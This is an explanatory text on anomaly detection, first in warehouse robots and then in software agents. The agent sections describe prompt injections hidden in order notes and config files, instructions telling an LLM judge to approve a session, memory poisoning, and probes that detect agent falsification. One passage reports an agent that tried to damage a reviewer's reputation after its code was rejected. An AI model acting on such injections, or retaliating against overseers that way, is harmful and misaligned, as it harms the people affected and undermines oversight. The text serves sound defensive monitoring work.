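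| Reading | Forecast | Measured | Standard deviation | Scaled residual | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.05 | −2.0 | 4.00 |
| Wheel current (A) | 5.0 | 6.2 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 5.76 |
| Turning rate (°/s) | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The sum is 12.01, which is enough for an alarm. None of the three readings would have raised an alarm alone, because the 99% threshold for a single reading is 2.58 standard deviations.

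The covariance matters when readings normally move together. For example, a heavy tote raises the current in both the left and the right motor. Suppose the residuals of the two currents have a correlation of 0.8. If both currents are two standard deviations too high, the pattern looks like a heavy load, and *d*² is 4.4, well below the threshold of 9.21 for two readings. If one current is two standard deviations too high and the other is two too low, it looks as if one motor is carrying part of the other's load, and *d*² is 40.

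Many robots get their forecasts from a Kalman filter, which corrects its estimate of the robot's state after every reading. These corrections can hide a slow fault. If a position sensor drifts by a millimetre a minute, the filter's estimate drifts with it and the residual stays small. Comparing the estimate with an independent reference, such as a floor marker, would reveal the error.

The average number of scores between false alarms is the inverse of the false-alarm rate, so at a rate of 1% and 10 scores a second, each robot would raise a false alarm every 10 seconds on average. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer, but a single reading then has to be much further from the forecast to raise an alarm, so small faults go unnoticed.

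### Adding up small errors

A worn bearing may raise the wheel current only slightly, but it raises it all the time. The cumulative sum, a test that the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, collects such evidence over many readings:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

Here *z*ₜ is the latest residual divided by its standard deviation, and *k* is a small allowance, often half the shift that the builder wants to detect. Normal residuals average zero, so subtracting *k* at each step tends to return the sum to zero. After a lasting rise of more than *k*, the sum climbs until it passes the threshold. A second sum with the sign of *z* reversed detects lasting falls. *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (2017) uses this two-sided form and restarts the test after each alarm.

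Suppose the forecast for robot 12's wheel current is 5.0 amps, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The allowance *k* is 0.5 and the threshold is 5. A dragging bearing adds about 0.7 amps from the fourth reading on.

| Reading | Current (A) | *z* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 4.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
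| 7 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 5.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 6.0 (alarm) |

The alarm came on the seventh reading taken during the fault, less than a second after the fault began. No reading was more than two standard deviations from the forecast, so testing each one separately at the 99% level would have raised no alarm.

With these settings, the one-sided test raises a false alarm about every 930 readings, or every minute and a half at 10 readings a second. Each point added to the threshold makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer and delays the detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by only two readings. A threshold of 11.4 gives roughly one false alarm per robot per day and detects such a shift after about 23 readings, or 2.3 seconds.

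These figures assume that the residuals follow a bell curve and that each is independent of the last, but real residuals often aren't independent. A rough patch of floor can raise a dozen readings in a row, and the sum climbs just as it would for a bad bearing. The builder therefore has to check the threshold against recordings of normal driving. Unlike the chi-squared test, the cumulative sum has no exact formula for the threshold. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) derives approximations for residuals from a Kalman filter, which accurately predicted performance in a simulated chemical reactor. It also analyses attackers who falsify sensor readings while staying just below the alarm threshold, and estimates how far they can push the machine off course.

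The test can't distinguish damage from a harmless lasting change. New tyres with more grip raise the current as steadily as a worn bearing does, so the alarm will keep going off until someone updates the forecast.

### Noise in the task or ignorance in the model

A forecast is unreliable in situations that the model's training data doesn't cover. This matters most for tasks that involve contact, such as gripping a crate, where data is hard to get because someone has to collect it on the real robot.

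*Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (Willibald and Lee, 2025) presents a detector that needs very few examples. In three demonstrations, a person guided a robot arm by hand to grip a standard plastic crate and lock it in place. The detector was trained only on these demonstrations and three successful runs by the robot itself.

Their software first divides the motion into five skills, such as approaching the crate and pushing the gripper down against its springs. For each skill, it fits a small set of bell-shaped distributions to the gripper's position, speed and contact force. Given the gripper's current position, the model returns the speed and force to expect there, with their covariance. The detector then works in two steps:

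1. It checks whether the current position resembles the training data. If the position is less probable under the model than every position in the training data, the detector gives no verdict on the force. When this continues, the robot carries on under a person's supervision and the new readings extend the model.
2. If the position is familiar, the detector calculates *d*, the square root of the chi-squared score, for the measured speed and force. A value above the largest one in the training data counts as anomalous, and 300 milliseconds of such values in a row raise an alarm.

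The first step deals with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's data and shrinks as more data is collected. The second deals with aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the task itself, which remains however many demonstrations people give. Suppose the force varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 4 newtons while the springs compress, but only 1 newton during the approach. An error of 6 newtons is then 1.5 standard deviations during compression and 6 during the approach, so it should raise an alarm only during the approach. If the gripper is 20 centimetres from anywhere it has been before, the model still returns a force and a range, but they mean very little. A detector without the first step would rely on that range anyway and could raise a false alarm or miss a collision.

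Willibald and Lee tested four anomalies: a person pushing the robot arm, a person pulling it away, a jammed slide in the gripper, and a misplaced crate. Their detector, which fits a separate model to each skill, raised an alarm in every anomalous run and in none of the normal ones. A single model fitted to the whole motion missed the jammed slide and the misplaced crate every time and raised false alarms in all the normal runs.

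The perfect score comes from a small number of runs of one task on one robot. The researchers recorded 62 runs and set aside 30% of them for testing. The threshold is the largest value in six examples, so one clumsy demonstration could raise it and make the detector less sensitive from then on.

### Rebuilding the input

Some signals have no usable motion model. For instance, it would be hard to write an equation linking the sound of a robot's lift to the force on its forks. A reconstruction detector learns such links from normal runs.

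The usual tool is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings into a few numbers and then rebuilds the readings from them. Those few numbers can't hold every detail, so the network learns regularities in the readings during training. On a straight aisle, for example, a robot's two wheels turn at nearly the same speed, so a single number can represent both. If one wheel slips, the network still rebuilds two similar speeds. The gap between the real and rebuilt values is the anomaly score.

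*A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder* (Park, Hoshi and Kemp, 2017) describes an early detector of this kind, built for a robot that feeds people with disabilities. The detector read 17 signals 20 times a second: sound volume, three components of the force on the spoon's handle, the torque in seven of the robot's joints, and the positions of the spoon and the user's mouth.

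The design has two additions to the plain autoencoder. LSTM layers carry a memory from one step to the next, so the same force can be normal while the spoon scoops yogurt and abnormal on the way to the mouth. The variational part makes the network output a range for each signal as well as a value. The anomaly score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the actual readings:

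score = −log *p*(*x*ₜ)

The same error therefore counts more where the network predicts a narrow range than where normal runs vary a lot. The researchers also added noise to the training inputs so that the network couldn't just copy them.

The threshold changes during the meal because even normal runs are harder to reconstruct at some moments than at others. A second model predicts the normal score from the three numbers in the bottleneck, and the detector raises an alarm when the actual score exceeds this prediction by a fixed margin. In the test, the varying threshold detected more anomalies than a constant one at the same false-alarm rate.

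Park and colleagues tested the detector on 352 feeding runs with eight people. Of these, 160 contained one of 12 kinds of anomaly, such as a spoon hitting the user, a covered face or a frozen system. They trained the detector on runs from seven people, tested it on runs from the eighth, and repeated this for each person. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.871, compared with 0.808 for the next best method. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous run scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector would give 1.

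Using all 17 signals helped only a little, since the same method scored 0.856 with just four hand-designed features. The 17-signal version was also pre-trained on 1,203 extra normal runs, which may explain part of the small gain. Many of the anomalies were staged. The participants were able-bodied adults aged 19 to 35, and a user with a tremor might trigger more false alarms.

An autoencoder can rebuild a fault accurately and so fail to flag it. This can happen if its bottleneck is wide enough to let it copy almost any input, or if the fault was common in the training data, as when robot 31 kept losing its position on the worn patch of floor. A builder can test for this by adding known faults to recorded data, for example by raising one motor's current by 20%, and checking that the anomaly score goes up.

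### Monitoring a learned policy

Suppose the warehouse installs a robot arm that moves items from totes into boxes. Its controller is a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and joint positions directly into movements. Engineers usually train such a network on recordings of people operating the robot. A vision-language-action model is a policy that also takes a written instruction, such as "put the mug in the box".

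The arm can fail at its task even when its motors work properly. If the gripper misses the mug and the arm moves to the box empty, the motor currents and joint positions may still look normal. Such failures are common. According to *SAFE* (2025), vision-language-action models succeeded in 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% at unfamiliar ones.

One approach measures how much a robot's observations differ from those in successful runs. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a detector trained only on successful runs. In its best version, a network learns to transform the image features and joint positions from those runs into noise that follows a bell curve. An unfamiliar observation ends up far from the curve's centre, and the squared distance is the anomaly score. A conformal method uses further successful runs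 to set a threshold for this score that varies over the course of a run.

Xu and colleagues tried several scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. They report a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of normal runs without an alarm, so guessing gives 50%. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because they average the results of the best score in each setting, whereas a builder has to choose one score in advance.

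Unfamiliar conditions caused many false alarms. When the robot had to wipe with a green towel after training with white and grey ones, or fold a towel that started out crumpled, some detectors raised an alarm on nearly every successful run. Recalibrating the threshold with successful runs from the new conditions helped. The researchers suggest that some of these alarms were reasonable, because the successful runs were often slow and jerky. However, an operator would probably consider most of them false if the robot finished the job.

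Another approach checks whether the policy's plans agree with each other. These policies often plan a short series of movements and replan after carrying out the first part, so consecutive plans overlap in time. If one plan moves the gripper left and the next moves it right for the same moment, the policy is probably uncertain. STAC, a detector that Agia and colleagues presented in 2024, samples many possible plans at each step and measures how much their distribution changes. When Xu and colleagues ran STAC with 256 plans, it took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 for FAIL-Detect, and typically detected failures only after a successful run would have ended. Checking consistency also can't detect a mistake when the plans agree, as when an arm reaches steadily for the wrong mug.

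Unlike FAIL-Detect, *SAFE* learns from failures. It feeds the activations of the policy's last layer into a network of one or two layers, which outputs a failure score. People only have to label each training run as a success or a failure, not mark when it went wrong. The idea came from a plot of these activations, in which failing runs from different tasks fell in the same region. This suggested that a detector trained on some tasks might work on others.

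In simulation, the better version of SAFE reached an average AUC of 0.78 on tasks it hadn't been trained on, compared with 0.74 for the best of the other methods. The detector adds less than a millisecond per step, because the policy computes the activations anyway. It needs access to the policy's internals, which a supplier may not give. It also needs a lot of failed runs. For the tests on a real arm, the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks.

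### Predicting what a planned movement will do

Some monitors are designed to raise the alarm before anything goes wrong. *MAIA* (Qiao, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) presents one built around a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras and the force sensor will record if the robot carries out its planned movements over the next 50 steps, or 1.7 seconds.

The researchers first trained the world model on normal runs. They then trained a smaller network on both normal and abnormal runs to estimate from the world model's predictions whether an anomaly was coming. For this they recorded 2,852 runs of 18 tasks that involve contact, such as inserting plugs, wiping bowls and pressing switches. People labelled every video frame as normal or anomalous.

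MAIA's balanced accuracy was 0.765 on the 13 tasks used for training and 0.710 on five new ones. It gave a lasting advance warning of only 46% of the anomalies in the training tasks and 41% in the new ones. Among anomalies with an advance warning, the median warning came 28 steps ahead on the training tasks and 25 on the new ones, or a little under a second. A builder should therefore not rely on advance warnings, and should keep a detector that reacts to the anomaly itself.

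Without force data, balanced accuracy fell from 0.765 to 0.665 on familiar tasks and from 0.710 to 0.648 on new ones. On familiar tasks, the drop was largest in wiping, where a cloth that has just lost contact with the surface looks almost the same on camera as one still pressing on it. On new tasks, it was largest in those where an object has to follow a fixed path.

Qiao and colleagues also tested two of the earlier detectors on their data:

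| Detector | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect's best score | 0.619 | 0.504 |
| SAFE | 0.724 | 0.495 |
| MAIA | 0.765 | 0.710 |

On new tasks, the two older detectors did no better than guessing. However, the comparison with SAFE favours MAIA, which had 10 training runs from each new task while SAFE had none. Without those runs, MAIA's balanced accuracy was 0.615, which reduces its lead over SAFE from 0.215 to 0.12. SAFE was also designed for a different question, whether the whole run will fail. Its result still shows that good performance on new tasks in one laboratory may not carry over to other tasks and robots.

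Predictions can also help the robot avoid failures. In another experiment, the policy proposed eight possible plans at a time, and the robot carried out the first part of the plan with the lowest predicted risk. This raised the success rate from 52.6% to 61.5%, with 540 trials for each method, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The gains came mostly from wiping and from tasks where an object has to follow a fixed path, while insertion didn't improve.

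Early alarms are hard to score fairly. Qiao and colleagues count a sustained warning before the anomaly as a success. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), which also monitors a robot through predicted futures, reports alarms before the failure separately and doesn't count them as detections. An alarm one second early could be a prediction or a false alarm that happened to come just before the failure. To tell them apart, a buyer needs to know how often the same detector raises an alarm when no failure follows.

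### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. A monitor can send it a camera image with a question such as "The robot should be placing a mug in the box. Is anything wrong?" The model may recognise a broken mug or a wrong item even if nobody at the warehouse has collected examples of either. It can also describe the problem, unlike an anomaly score.

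Cameras and force sensors complement each other. Willibald, Sliwowski and Lee (2025) point out in *Multimodal Anomaly Detection with a Mixture-of-Experts* that a vision-language model can recognise liquid outside a cup, while a force-based detector finds deviations in how the robot moves and pushes. They combine the two by following whichever detector is more confident. In the crate experiment, a trained vision model also detected the misplaced crate sooner than the force-based detector, because the gap was visible before the gripper encountered an abnormal force.

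The main drawback of a large model is delay. Willibald and Lee's force-based detector responded in 5 milliseconds, while Pixtral-12B, a general vision-language model from 2024, took 10 to 15 seconds. A warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 15 metres in 10 seconds. Sending the model fewer images saves computing time but adds to the delay. In the surgical-robot study, the vision-language model received one frame a second, so an event could be almost a second old before the model received an image of it.

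Pixtral was also unreliable. It detected between 50% and 75% of the runs with each kind of anomaly and judged only 44% of the normal runs correctly. It described the images accurately but often couldn't determine whether they showed a problem. Most of its detections came from the skill exceeding the time limit in the prompt, which a simple timer could have detected. These results come from a few runs and an old model, and newer models may do much better. Still, the results show that a builder should test the verdicts separately from the descriptions.

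A small, specialised model can be much faster. ConditionNET, which Willibald and Lee also tested, produced a result in 20 milliseconds and detected every anomalous run. But it needed 79 labelled example runs of the task and raised false alarms on two thirds of the normal test runs.

A monitor can also reserve the large model for doubtful cases. In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026), a fast detector first compares camera images with stored demonstrations. A vision-language model then examines any anomalies and filters out the harmless ones, such as an irrelevant change in the background. At the packing station, the arm could pause at each alarm until the model has classified the anomaly. With 100 alarms a day and a 12-second wait for each, the arm would stand still for 20 minutes a day. The more serious risk is that the model classifies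 a real failure as harmless and the arm starts moving again.

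## Detecting anomalies in software agents

Engineers can often forecast a robot's next reading from the physical laws that limit its movement, but they have to build the dispatch agent's baseline from earlier traces because no such laws govern which tool it calls next. A session can differ from that baseline in its length, the order or contents of its calls, or the reasons the agent writes down.

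### Why baselines for people fit badly

Security teams have long kept baselines for employees, such as their usual working hours and the number of files they open. These baselines work because people sleep, type slowly and do one job at a time. If a clerk's account makes 70 database queries a minute at 3 a.m., someone has probably stolen the password. The dispatch agent normally works at about that pace, averaging 73 tool calls a minute for 16 hours a day across 10,000 sessions of seven calls each.

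The time of day can still help detect anomalies if the baseline follows the account's own schedule. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of attack detection in security logs, tested a baseline of how much data each account handles in each database table at each hour. This baseline detected 29 of 39 data thefts that showed up in only one log, and added no false alarms. A version that ignored the hour raised alarms on the nightly backups.

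A conventional program usually repeats the same steps when it gets the same input, but an agent that runs on a language model may take different ones. In one test in *AgentSpy* (2026), an agent that was checking citations searched the web on its third run, although the task didn't call for it. A baseline built from the first two runs would flag that search. Each kind of task therefore needs its own baseline, built from many runs.

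Analysts tend to interpret suspicious behaviour through human motives, such as money or ideology. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes an agent instructed to get its code accepted. When a reviewer rejected the code, the agent tried to damage the reviewer's reputation. This served its assigned goal, but it doesn't resemble the patterns analysts know from human attackers.

### Counts and rates

The detectors that need the least computation measure a session's duration, token use, consecutive failures and number of calls to each tool, and compare each figure with its usual range. This check takes well under a millisecond and doesn't require the text of prompts or replies.

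A monitor that counts failed queries in a session should compare the count with those of other sessions running in the same minute. If 2% of stock queries fail and the failures are independent, the probability of five in a row is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. But when the database goes down, the failures are not independent, and every session fails five times in a row. If only one session is failing, the problem is probably in that session.

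An agent may take many steps just because its task is hard. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes a set of rules for intervening in agents' runs, including one that stopped those that went on too long. The developers switched this rule off after deployment data showed that tasks with more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time.

Counting is a good way to detect loops, but some are hard to spot. The dispatch agent might ask for a free bay in five differently worded queries and get the same answer each time. *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (2025) found that checking only the structure of the calls misses some of these loops. Its proposed method also compares the content of the repeated steps, so it needs more data from the trace than counts alone.

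A classifier can combine many such figures. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on two sets of traces, with 4,275 and 894 runs. They looked for "silent" failures, such as loops and missing details, which produce no error message. A method that learned from labelled failures reached up to 98% accuracy, and one that mainly learned the boundary of normal behaviour reached up to 96%.

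However, accuracy is a poor measure of how well a monitor detects rare events. If five in 10,000 sessions were bad, a warehouse monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.95% accurate. A detector with a high score can also raise far more false alarms than expected. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), another detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, raised false alarms on 66.7% of harmless data.

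### The order of calls

Some bad sessions contain exactly the usual calls in the wrong order. Suppose the dispatch agent has to check that an aisle is clear before it sends a robot there. A normal session with two robots looks like this:

```
read_orders → query_stock → check_aisle → send_robot
            → check_aisle → send_robot → close_batch
```

In a bad session, the agent sends each robot first and checks afterwards:

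```
read_orders → query_stock → send_robot → check_aisle
            → send_robot → check_aisle → close_batch
```

Each session contains seven calls, including two checks and two dispatches. If the sessions also take the same time and use the same number of tokens, no threshold on counts can tell them apart.

An order-based detector can. The simplest version is a first-order Markov model, which estimates from past sessions how likely each call is to follow the one before it. The anomaly score adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

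score = −Σ ln *P*(*a*ᵢ | *a*ᵢ₋₁)

where *a*ᵢ is the current call and *a*ᵢ₋₁ the previous one. With invented but plausible probabilities, the two sessions score as follows:

| Transition | Normal session: probability | Adds | Bad session: probability | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd call | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2nd to 3rd | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 3rd to 4th | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
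| 4th to 5th | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 5th to 6th | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 6th to 7th | 0.35 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| **Total** | | **1.82** | | **12.64** |

If 99% of normal seven-call sessions score below 8, the bad session raises an alarm. Most of its score comes from two transitions: sending a robot straight after the stock query, and closing the batch straight after a check. The first raises the score to 6.96 as soon as the agent calls the robot. If the monitor also has a threshold for single transitions, it can hold that command before the robot moves.

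Longer sessions have higher totals, which makes it hard to set a single threshold. At the normal session's average of 0.30 per transition, a harmless session of 40 calls would total about 12, nearly as much as the bad one. Dividing by the number of transitions fixes this but makes isolated errors harder to detect, because a single transition worth 6.91 raises the average of a 40-call session by only 0.18. Using both the average and the largest single value is safer.

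The builder must also give unseen transitions a small probability, since the logarithm of zero would make the score infinite. After the warehouse adds a new tool, every session that uses it will score high until the model is retrained on new data.

Sequence models can raise a lot of false alarms. The one tested in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* added 1,425 a day when its output went straight into the detection pipeline. The researchers left it out of their default configuration and suggested acting on its alarms only when another detector flagged the same activity. Security logs differ from agent traces, but both contain many rare, harmless sequences.

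### Checking where the contents came from

The Markov model uses only tool names. If the agent checks aisle 7 and then sends the robot down aisle 9, the tool calls are in a normal order, so the session passes. Detecting this error requires a provenance check, which traces each value in a command back to its source.

In the warehouse, the aisle in a `send_robot` command should match the aisle in the latest successful check. The destination should come from the stock database, and a bay number that appears only in a customer's order note should trigger an alarm. Simple programs can make these comparisons when the agent copies values exactly, but they work poorly when it paraphrases or combines its inputs.

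Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, present a detector that combines checks of order and content. It uses only the tools' inputs, outputs and order, all of which a gateway can record without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. It builds the baseline from normal traces in three steps:

1. It sorts the tools into levels, according to where they appear in the traces. Tools on the same level can occur in either order.
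2. It splits each trace into short units. In their example of a medical triage agent, a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress may get the orthopaedic checklist before or after the psychiatric one. The two orders produce the same two units.
3. A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit normally occurs. For example, knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

A new trace counts as abnormal if it contains an unfamiliar unit. If all its units are familiar, a language model checks whether the conditions fit. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would fail this second check, even if the agent had made the same sequence of calls many times.

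The researchers tested TraceAegis on the triage agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal traces and deliberately created 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contained unfamiliar sequences, caused by improper requests or malicious tool replies. The other half had familiar sequences, but their contents didn't fit.

Results depended heavily on the language model the detector used. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis detected 96% of abnormal traces in triage and 93% in purchasing. With the much smaller Gemma-3-27B, it detected 93% in triage and 71% in purchasing. The paper doesn't report false-alarm rates, but rates calculated from its other figures range from about 1% to 36%, depending on the model and task.

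The same language models also judged the traces without TraceAegis. GPT-OSS-120B detected 78% of the abnormal triage traces on its own and 97% as part of TraceAegis, but its implied false-alarm rate also rose, from 2% to nearly 8%. At that rate, the warehouse would get about 770 false alarms a day instead of 200, so the model could be less usable with TraceAegis despite detecting more abnormal traces.

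TraceAegis was also tested on attacks by a technology company's internal testers against an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. It detected 132 of 140 abnormal sequences. In one, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying the results, the same kind of ordering error as sending a robot before checking the aisle. The agent was a real system, but the attacks were staged, and the paper doesn't report how many alarms the company's normal work triggered.

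The agents in these tests followed fairly fixed workflows, which suits a method that sorts tools into levels. In the warehouse, however, checks and dispatches alternate when a session involves several robots. The procedure would then put both tools on the same level and treat them as interchangeable, so the swapped session would pass the order check. Splitting the trace by robot would avoid this. Contaminated training data causes a similar problem, because a single faulty trace can make two tools interchangeable and later traces can't reverse that. A Markov model is less sensitive to such traces, since one in thousands barely changes its probabilities.

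### Detectors trained on whole traces

Other detectors learn from everything in the trace, including the text. Training them takes more data and computing time, but a small detector can still produce a score quickly.

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) detects anomalies in applications where several agents work together. It uses autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and rebuild it. One autoencoder processes performance figures such as duration, tokens and tool use. Another processes numerical representations of the text that the agents' models produce. A third combines the compressed outputs of the first two.

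The researchers used seven applications, including trip planners and a property-search team, and recorded more than 2,000 normal runs of each. They induced the failures by inserting instructions into a user's request (direct injection) or into a web page that the agent reads (indirect injection). They also put false entries in a database (memory poisoning) and asked questions chosen to provoke invented facts and bias. Half of the 200 runs in each test set contained a failure.

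Each cell in the table below gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate, for one of the five main kinds of failure. LogBERT is a detector that learns the order of log events, and the judge is GPT-4o, a language model from 2024.

| Induced failure | LumiMAS, combined | LogBERT | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 65% / 12% | 42% / 41% | 21% / 6% |
| Bias | 65% / 33% | 89% / 87% | 93% / 11% |
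| Direct injection | 84% / 24% | 87% / 72% | 90% / 49% |
| Indirect injection | 94% / 6% | 97% / 5% | 97% / 87% |
| Memory poisoning | 61% / 65% | 86% / 40% | 89% / 30% |

LogBERT worked well only for indirect injection, where a malicious website lured the agent into following one link after another, which changed the sequence of events. A false database entry or a biased answer may leave the sequence unchanged, so a detector that relies on event order has little to detect. LumiMAS did worse than guessing on memory poisoning, flagging a larger share of the normal runs than of the poisoned ones.

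On average, the combined detector took 0.057 seconds per run and had a false-alarm rate of 26.7%. At that rate, the warehouse would get about 2,670 false alarms a day. A language model that reviewed the alarms reduced the false-alarm rate by about 60%, which would still leave roughly 1,070 a day. The researchers chose the detector's threshold using runs with known failures, and a new site may not have such runs.

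Solomon and colleagues found that replacing a tool required retraining, but switching to a task with a similar meaning usually didn't. Retraining took about an hour on an ordinary processor, but collecting 2,000 normal runs after each major change could take much longer. The dispatch agent, however, would produce that many in less than a day.

TrajAD, which labels a trace and locates the first faulty step, learns from examples of errors as well as normal behaviour. Liu and colleagues made its training data by inserting errors into traces from an existing collection. They changed a thought or an action, added a useless detour, or made the agent continue after its task was finished. A language model then wrote the rest of the trace so that it followed from the error. The researchers paired each altered trace with its original, which gave 63,484 traces, half of them normal. They checked 500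 samples by hand and agreed with the labelled error type in 96.2% of cases and the labelled location in 94.5%.

They used this data to fine-tune a small language model (4 billion parameters). It scored about 82% on precision, recall and F1 (which combines the first two). Without this training, the same model had an F1 of 70%, and a model twice its size did no better. The paper gives no false-alarm rate.

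Locating the error was much harder than detecting it. TrajAD gave the right step and a roughly matching description of the error in 53.75% of cases, while the untrained models stayed below 10%. On a type of task missing from its training data, TrajAD detected anomalies almost as well as a version trained on that task, but its score for locating them fell to 38%. An agent that automatically returned to the step TrajAD identified could therefore often restart from the wrong point.

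Synthetic errors are useful because the researcher knows exactly where each one begins. However, a language model wrote everything after the error, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise that model's style. Real errors can also consist of several small misjudgements with no clear first step.

### Language models as judges

A general language model can judge a trace without training on the site's data. The user describes the agent's job in the prompt and asks whether anything in the trace is wrong. Because the model can use the meaning of the text, it may flag a case where a customer's note improperly set a robot's destination. It can also give a supervisor reasons for its verdict.

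Having a language model judge every run is expensive at scale. In the LumiMAS tests, a judge used about 2,200 to 6,600 tokens and took 5 to 18 seconds per run. At that rate, 10,000 warehouse sessions a day would use about 22 to 66 million tokens. The verdict might also arrive after a six-second dispatch session had ended.

The GPT-4o judge's false-alarm rate ranged from 6% to 87% in those tests, so a builder can't assume that a rate measured on one application will hold for another. Newer models may do better, but the task remains difficult. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites a study of false success, in which an agent appears to have completed a task but hasn't. In that study, no combination of the five judges and five prompting strategies tested achieved an AUC above 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5.

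Omissions are especially hard to detect. If the dispatch agent fails to reserve stock, every remaining call looks normal and the text reads smoothly. *Structural Baselines* therefore tests a detector that compares each step with a reference built from successful runs, which gives it a basis for detecting omissions.

Judges can also mistake unusual details for dangerous ones. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), language models searched computer logs for signs of an attack. They explained real attacks fairly accurately, but they also flagged a lot of harmless activity, often because of odd names or high volumes. A judge in the warehouse could make a similar mistake during a December rush.

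Selecting evidence more carefully may help. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe judges that first pick out relevant fragments of a long trace, and others that examine each agent separately before looking at the whole. However, the first step may discard the one fragment that matters, and the final judge can't recover it. Wang and colleagues also compare nine studies of anomaly detection in agent logs, and find only four methods that can give a result while the agent is still running.

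Attackers can also target the judge. An attacker who hides an instruction in an order note can add a sentence telling any reviewer to approve the session. The judge's prompt should mark the trace as untrusted, but a language model may still follow instructions in it. A fixed-rule check doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't follow instructions in the text.

### Classifiers on internal activations

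While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An activation classifier, or probe, uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is doing something undesirable. In the simplest version, the probability is

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations at one point in the network, *w* holds a learned weight for each number, *b* is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Like *SAFE*, the detector for robot arms, such a classifier adds very little computing time, whereas a judge has to process the whole trace again.

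Commercial services generally don't provide model activations, but an operator may be able to feed the agent's trace through a second model and use that model's activations instead. *AgentDecept* (2026) did this with traces from Gemini agents, using the open model GLM-4.7-Flash. Running a second model removes some of the cost advantage, and its activations show how it processes the text rather than how the agent produced it.

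The results in *AgentDecept* show how a high AUC can mislead. The paper's classifier for falsification had an AUC of 0.979, but when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the traces with falsification. At 1%, it detected only 18.9%.

Those false-alarm rates apply to single turns, and a session contains several. If a session has 10 turns and the errors are independent, the share of normal sessions with at least one false alarm is

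1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

at the 2% setting, and about 10% at the 1% setting. Errors within a session probably aren't independent, so the true figures may be lower, but a builder should measure the rate per session before comparing this classifier with others.

Another obstacle is that a well-run site has few bad sessions to learn from. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) found that when bad examples are very scarce, training with many normal examples generally works better than training with equal numbers of normal and bad ones. Adding bad examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, though adding too many of them made the classifier worse. The warehouse could therefore start with a few confirmed incidents instead of waiting months for hundreds.

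A shift supervisor can't tell from a classifier's thousands of weights why it reached its verdict. *GateWatch* (2026) presents a classifier that uses simple logical rules and reached 95.49% accuracy in one test. The best ordinary activation classifier was more accurate but had no rules a person could read.

### What written reasoning adds

An agent can take the same actions in two sessions for different reasons, and its commands alone don't show the difference. Suppose the dispatch agent sends robot 12 through the north passage. The detour is sensible if the agent cites a blocked aisle in its reasoning, but if it cites an instruction in a customer's note, someone has probably found a way to control the robots.

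An agent's stated reasoning can also reveal a change before its results do. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that continues to approve 73% of credit applications but starts doing so for different reasons. A monitor that tracks only the approval rate would miss the change, while one that compares the agent's stated reasons with earlier ones could detect it. Because the agent usually writes its reasoning before it acts, a fast enough monitor can block the action.

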